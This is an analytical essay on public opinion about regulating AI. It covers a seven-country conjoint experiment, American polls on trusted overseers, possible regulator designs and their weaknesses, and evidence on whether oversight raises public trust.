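Most people want AI regulated even if they distrust their government. Trust seems to have more effect on whom they want to regulate it. When American pollsters offer a choice, respondents usually prefer independent experts to officials and companies by a wide margin. It is much less certain whether stronger oversight would raise trust. The evidence is mostly people's statements about what would reassure them, and very little of it measures trust before and after an actual improvement in oversight.

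### An experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policies whose features vary at random so that researchers can measure the effect of each feature. The experiment, from December 2025, included 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

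Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents saw nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks. They then chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale.

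Proposals for safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals for innovation. The preferences for government over technology firms and for international over national rules were about 3 points each.

The 12-point gap understates how people chose when they had to decide between safety and innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so the purpose could not affect the choice. If safety proposals won 56% of the time overall, their share p in the other pairs follows from

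0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × p = 56%, so p ≈ 61%.

The public clearly prefers safety, but by the same calculation it prefers government to technology firms only slightly, by about 53% to 47%.

The table gives the results by country, with average agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation | Safety or innovation | Government or technology firms | National or international |
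|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Leans towards safety, not clearly | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
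| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Brazilians are more open to private rules because their state is less well equipped to govern complex technology, and that the Chinese and Americans are less interested in international rules because their countries lead in AI. Both explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them.

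In the experiment, highly educated, high-income people in professional or managerial jobs still preferred safety, but the effect was 8.5 points smaller than among people with none of these advantages. They also leaned more towards government. Most people who write AI policy probably belong to the advantaged group, so they may underestimate how strongly other people favour safety.

About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention test, though the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed. None of the three settings was frontier model development. The choice between government and firms was about who would develop the rules, not who would check that companies obeyed them, and independent experts were not an option.

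### Wanting rules from a government one distrusts

People who trusted their government were not clearly more likely than others to want AI regulated. After accounting for country, age, education and other differences, those with high trust scored 0.12 points higher on the seven-point scale than those with low trust (95% confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.28). People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

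A comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. In Pew's 2025 survey, Indians had the most trust in their own country to regulate AI, but they show the least support for regulation among the countries compared here. Americans trusted their own country far less and support regulation more.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found a different result in a 2023 American survey, in which people who trusted the government more were more supportive of regulation. Its questions covered strong measures, including bans on some kinds of AI, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether AI "requires regulation". Someone who distrusts officials may want rules but hesitate to give those officials the power to ban a technology.

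A person might reasonably want rules from a body she distrusts. Suppose she thinks government inspectors would catch three out of ten dangerous models. She could fairly tell a pollster that they are ineffective, but if nobody would catch any without them, she still has good reason to want inspectors. The more dangerous she thinks the models are, the stronger that reason is.

Distrust of government should turn people against regulation only if they expect regulation to do more harm than good, for example because officials would use it to punish critics or protect large companies. Some opponents of heavy regulation expect this. For most people, though, distrust seems to affect which regulator they prefer. In the experiment, people with high trust in their government preferred government over technology firms more strongly than people with low trust did.

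### Whom Americans would choose

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation in October 2026 and 12% wanted less. Respondents could pick three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. Navigator is aligned with the Democrats, but little in this result obviously helps the party.

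Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers, has asked a similar question several times, and experts have come first each time. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a narrower Gallup question about who should test AI systems before release.

| Poll | Question | Independent experts | Government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test AI for safety before release | 72% | 48% | 37% |
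| Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) | Trust to make sure AI has proper guardrails | 56% | 42% (federal agencies) | 50% |
| Fathom's *AI Governance*, spring 2026 | Trust to govern AI | 71% | 51% (federal agencies) | 61% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Most trusted to regulate AI, three choices | 48% | 33% (a new agency) | 21% |

People trusted companies more than federal agencies in Fathom's polls, but preferred a new agency to companies in Navigator's. Fathom asked about each body separately, so people could say they trusted all of them, while Navigator made people choose between them. The new agency also does not exist yet, so it has no past failures.

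Trust in every group rose between the two Fathom polls, by 15 points for experts and 9 for federal agencies. Pew found growing doubt about the government over a partly overlapping period, so a change in Fathom's questions or sample may explain much of the rise.

Fathom's 2025 focus groups give some of the reasons for distrust that most polls leave out. A Democratic voter in California said that legislators "aren't AI experts", and an independent in Ohio called the federal government "very slow". At least some ordinary people, then, doubt that government has the expertise or speed to keep up with AI, though four focus groups can't show how many.

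Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults, commissioned in autumn 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. The institute released the poll with a call to prohibit superintelligence, and its president said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", according to its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The 95% seems to be everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development, so it would count people with no firm view as opponents of a race. The ranking of overseers is more believable,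 because polls from sponsors with other aims also put scientists or experts near the top.

A RAND survey suggests that these preferences are not very firm. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 Americans in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". The researchers treat this as having no opinion, but some respondents may have meant that they trusted none of the options. Among people who named somebody, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership. Operating an AI system also differs from overseeing it, just as a person might trust a government to inspect a nuclear reactor but not to run one.

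The phrase "independent experts" also implies that these people are knowledgeable and unbiased, whereas "federal agencies" can remind respondents of bad experiences with them. In practice, somebody has to appoint and pay the experts, and only a government can give them the legal right to enter a developer's offices. Still, the responses show that people want somebody other than politicians or developers to judge whether AI is safe. Americans seem to accept a larger role for both groups in writing the rules. In the Gallup survey, 54% thought the government should create rules for AI companies, and 53% thought the companies should create shared rules together.

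### Designs for an overseer, and how each could lose its independence

An agency like the FDA would keep a model off the market until the developer had given its reviewers convincing evidence of safety. Rethink Priorities estimated in an earlier American poll that 70% favoured such regulation and 21% opposed it. But the FDA gets nearly half of its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates, and in return it agrees to targets for the speed of its reviews. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although 10 of its 11 outside advisers had judged the main evidence insufficient. A congressional inquiry later criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with the manufacturer. An AI agency with few experts of its own might depend even more on developers to explain their models.

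Competing private verifiers, licensed by the government as in the FRONTIER Act, would give experts more of the technical work. Under the model in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies choose whether to take part, and those that pass get a mark of trust and more certainty about their legal position. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the idea and 17% a negative one. Fathom wrote the description that respondents heard, so an opponent's wording might well have drawn less support.

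Verifiers could compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top grades to many investments that later collapsed. The government could publish how many models each verifier passes and how many of those later cause incidents. Assigning verifiers to companies, as in the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors, would be a stronger safeguard.

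An expert body that works independently of the government comes closest to what people say they want. America's National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates crashes and publishes its conclusions, but it can't order an airline or manufacturer to do anything. An AI equivalent could have examined the whole history of the Hugging Face attack without letting OpenAI limit the inquiry. Fixed terms of office protect such a body only if presidents respect them. In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed their removal only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Experts can also lose their independence less visibly, if they hope to work for an AI company later.

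Sargent and colleagues describe a proposal for an international organisation that would keep a register of approved developers and inspect their training sites. It would depend on its member states for money, staff and access, so a powerful member could weaken it by withholding them. The United States was the World Health Organization's largest funder when it announced in January 2025 that it would leave.

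Support for an international body is also weakest in China and the United States, where it would need support most. In the conjoint experiment, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. In Fathom's 2026 poll, 49% of Americans preferred international coordination on very advanced AI and 41% preferred to keep full American control. Yet Sargent and colleagues found that people who care more about monitoring are more likely to want a multinational partnership. Each extra point of importance that respondents gave monitoring on a ten-point scale was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a partnership over "none of the above", compared with 12% higher odds of choosing the US government.

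### What would reassure people, and what has changed their minds

People in many countries say that oversight would make them more comfortable with AI. In a British survey of about 3,500 people in late 2024, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said that laws and regulation would do so, up from 62% about two years earlier. Separate polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 89% of people in Britain supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*. In a 2025 study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 83% said that assurances such as human oversight and independent checks would make them more willing to trust AI systems.

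These answers are good evidence that people want oversight, but weak evidence that it would raise their trust. It is easy to say that more protection would make you feel better, and people often predict their own feelings poorly. Someone might welcome a regulator in principle and then distrust the real one because of who runs it. Being comfortable with AI is also different from trusting the body that oversees it.

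Studies that measure a change in attitudes are much rarer than ordinary surveys. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% were ordinary surveys, and 12.4%, or about 31 studies, were survey experiments. The review reports that trust in an AI system often depends on trust in the institution around it, so people may trust a diagnostic tool because they trust their health service. If so, a certificate from a government that people distrust might not reassure them.

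In a Swiss survey of 302 people, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues found in 2023 that a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy raised people's stated trust in it and their willingness to use it. But the participants were rating imagined uses of AI, so their own health and money weren't at risk.

A better test would measure trust before and after a real reform, in places with and without it. If trust in AI oversight rose from 54% to 60% in countries that created an inspectorate and from 50% to 54% in similar countries that did not, the inspectorate's estimated effect would be 6 − 4 = 2 percentage points. Researchers could run this test on the EU's AI Act, which has been enforced since August 2026, if they have a comparable survey from before then.

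#### Citizens' assemblies

Biały and colleagues find that knowing about public deliberation seems to affect whether people consider the use of AI legitimate. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear from experts, discuss a subject for several days and make recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in 2024 with 60 people. An assembly could address people's complaint that nobody asks them what the rules should be, and its members could judge a proposed regulator with much more information than poll respondents get.

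However, 60 Belgians are only about one in 200,000, so even if they all left the assembly trusting the government more, national opinion would hardly change unless many other people heard about the assembly and believed that its members were like them. An assembly can also do harm if the government ignores it. France's climate assembly of 150 people made 149 proposals, and President Macron promised to pass on nearly all of them unfiltered. Many were later dropped or weakened, and when the members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its handling of their work.

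#### Aircraft and nuclear power

Experience with older regulators shows that public confidence can be slow to follow a reform. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the agency that regulated Japan's reactors belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012, Japan replaced it with a separate regulator and stricter rules. The Asahi Shimbun newspaper's polls first found majority support for restarting reactors in 2023, after energy prices had risen sharply. Supporting restarts is not the same as trusting the regulator, but the delay suggests that the new body did not win people over quickly.

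Public confidence can fall much faster than it grows. AP-NORC found that 71% of Americans considered air travel safe in early 2024, and 64% did in February 2025, shortly after a collision over Washington killed 67 people. An AI regulator might similarly lose in a week much of the trust it had taken years to earn.

Other regulators may be better judges than the public of whether an overseer deserves trust, because they know what to look for. For decades, foreign authorities largely relied on the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of American aircraft. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the EU's aviation agency insisted on its own review and cleared the aircraft two months after the FAA did. If foreign testing institutes accepted an American AI regulator's findings without repeating the work, that would be better evidence of the regulator's quality than a rise in a poll.

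### When trust and good oversight move apart

Better oversight can lower trust at first, because it reveals problems the public hadn't heard about. Suppose AI systems cause ten serious incidents a year and the public hears about two. A new law then forces companies to disclose every incident, and the number falls to six. AI has become safer, but the public now hears about three times as many incidents.

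In April 2021, American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine after finding six cases of a rare blood clot among nearly 7 million doses. They did what a good regulator should do by noticing a very small risk and acting on it, but YouGov's polling found that the share of Americans who considered the vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37%. Experiments on government transparency also give little reason to expect quick gains in trust. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues ran experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea and found that transparency had a small and sometimes negative effect on trust.

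This is not a good argument for secrecy, since people who later learn of a hidden incident have reason to doubt everything else they were told. An AI regulator could soften the effect by publishing both each fault and what it did about it. A report that inspectors found a security flaw and the company fixed it the next day gives people a reason to think that oversight works. It is unclear how much this would help, because the experiments on AI have mostly tested attitudes to the technology and not to its regulators.

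Trust can also rise without better oversight. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who doubted the government's ability to regulate AI fell by 9 points between 2024 and 2026, although Congress passed no broad law on AI oversight in that time. A reassuring label can also raise trust without better oversight behind it. The company TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, and the economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Honest sites had less need of a seal, and TRUSTe's standards were too lax to exclude dishonest ones.

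Fathom's verification would be voluntary too, so careless developers might be especially keen to get a certificate. Strict tests would prevent most of them from getting one. Publishing the names of developers that failed would also help, but it might discourage others from applying. That is an argument for making the checks compulsory.
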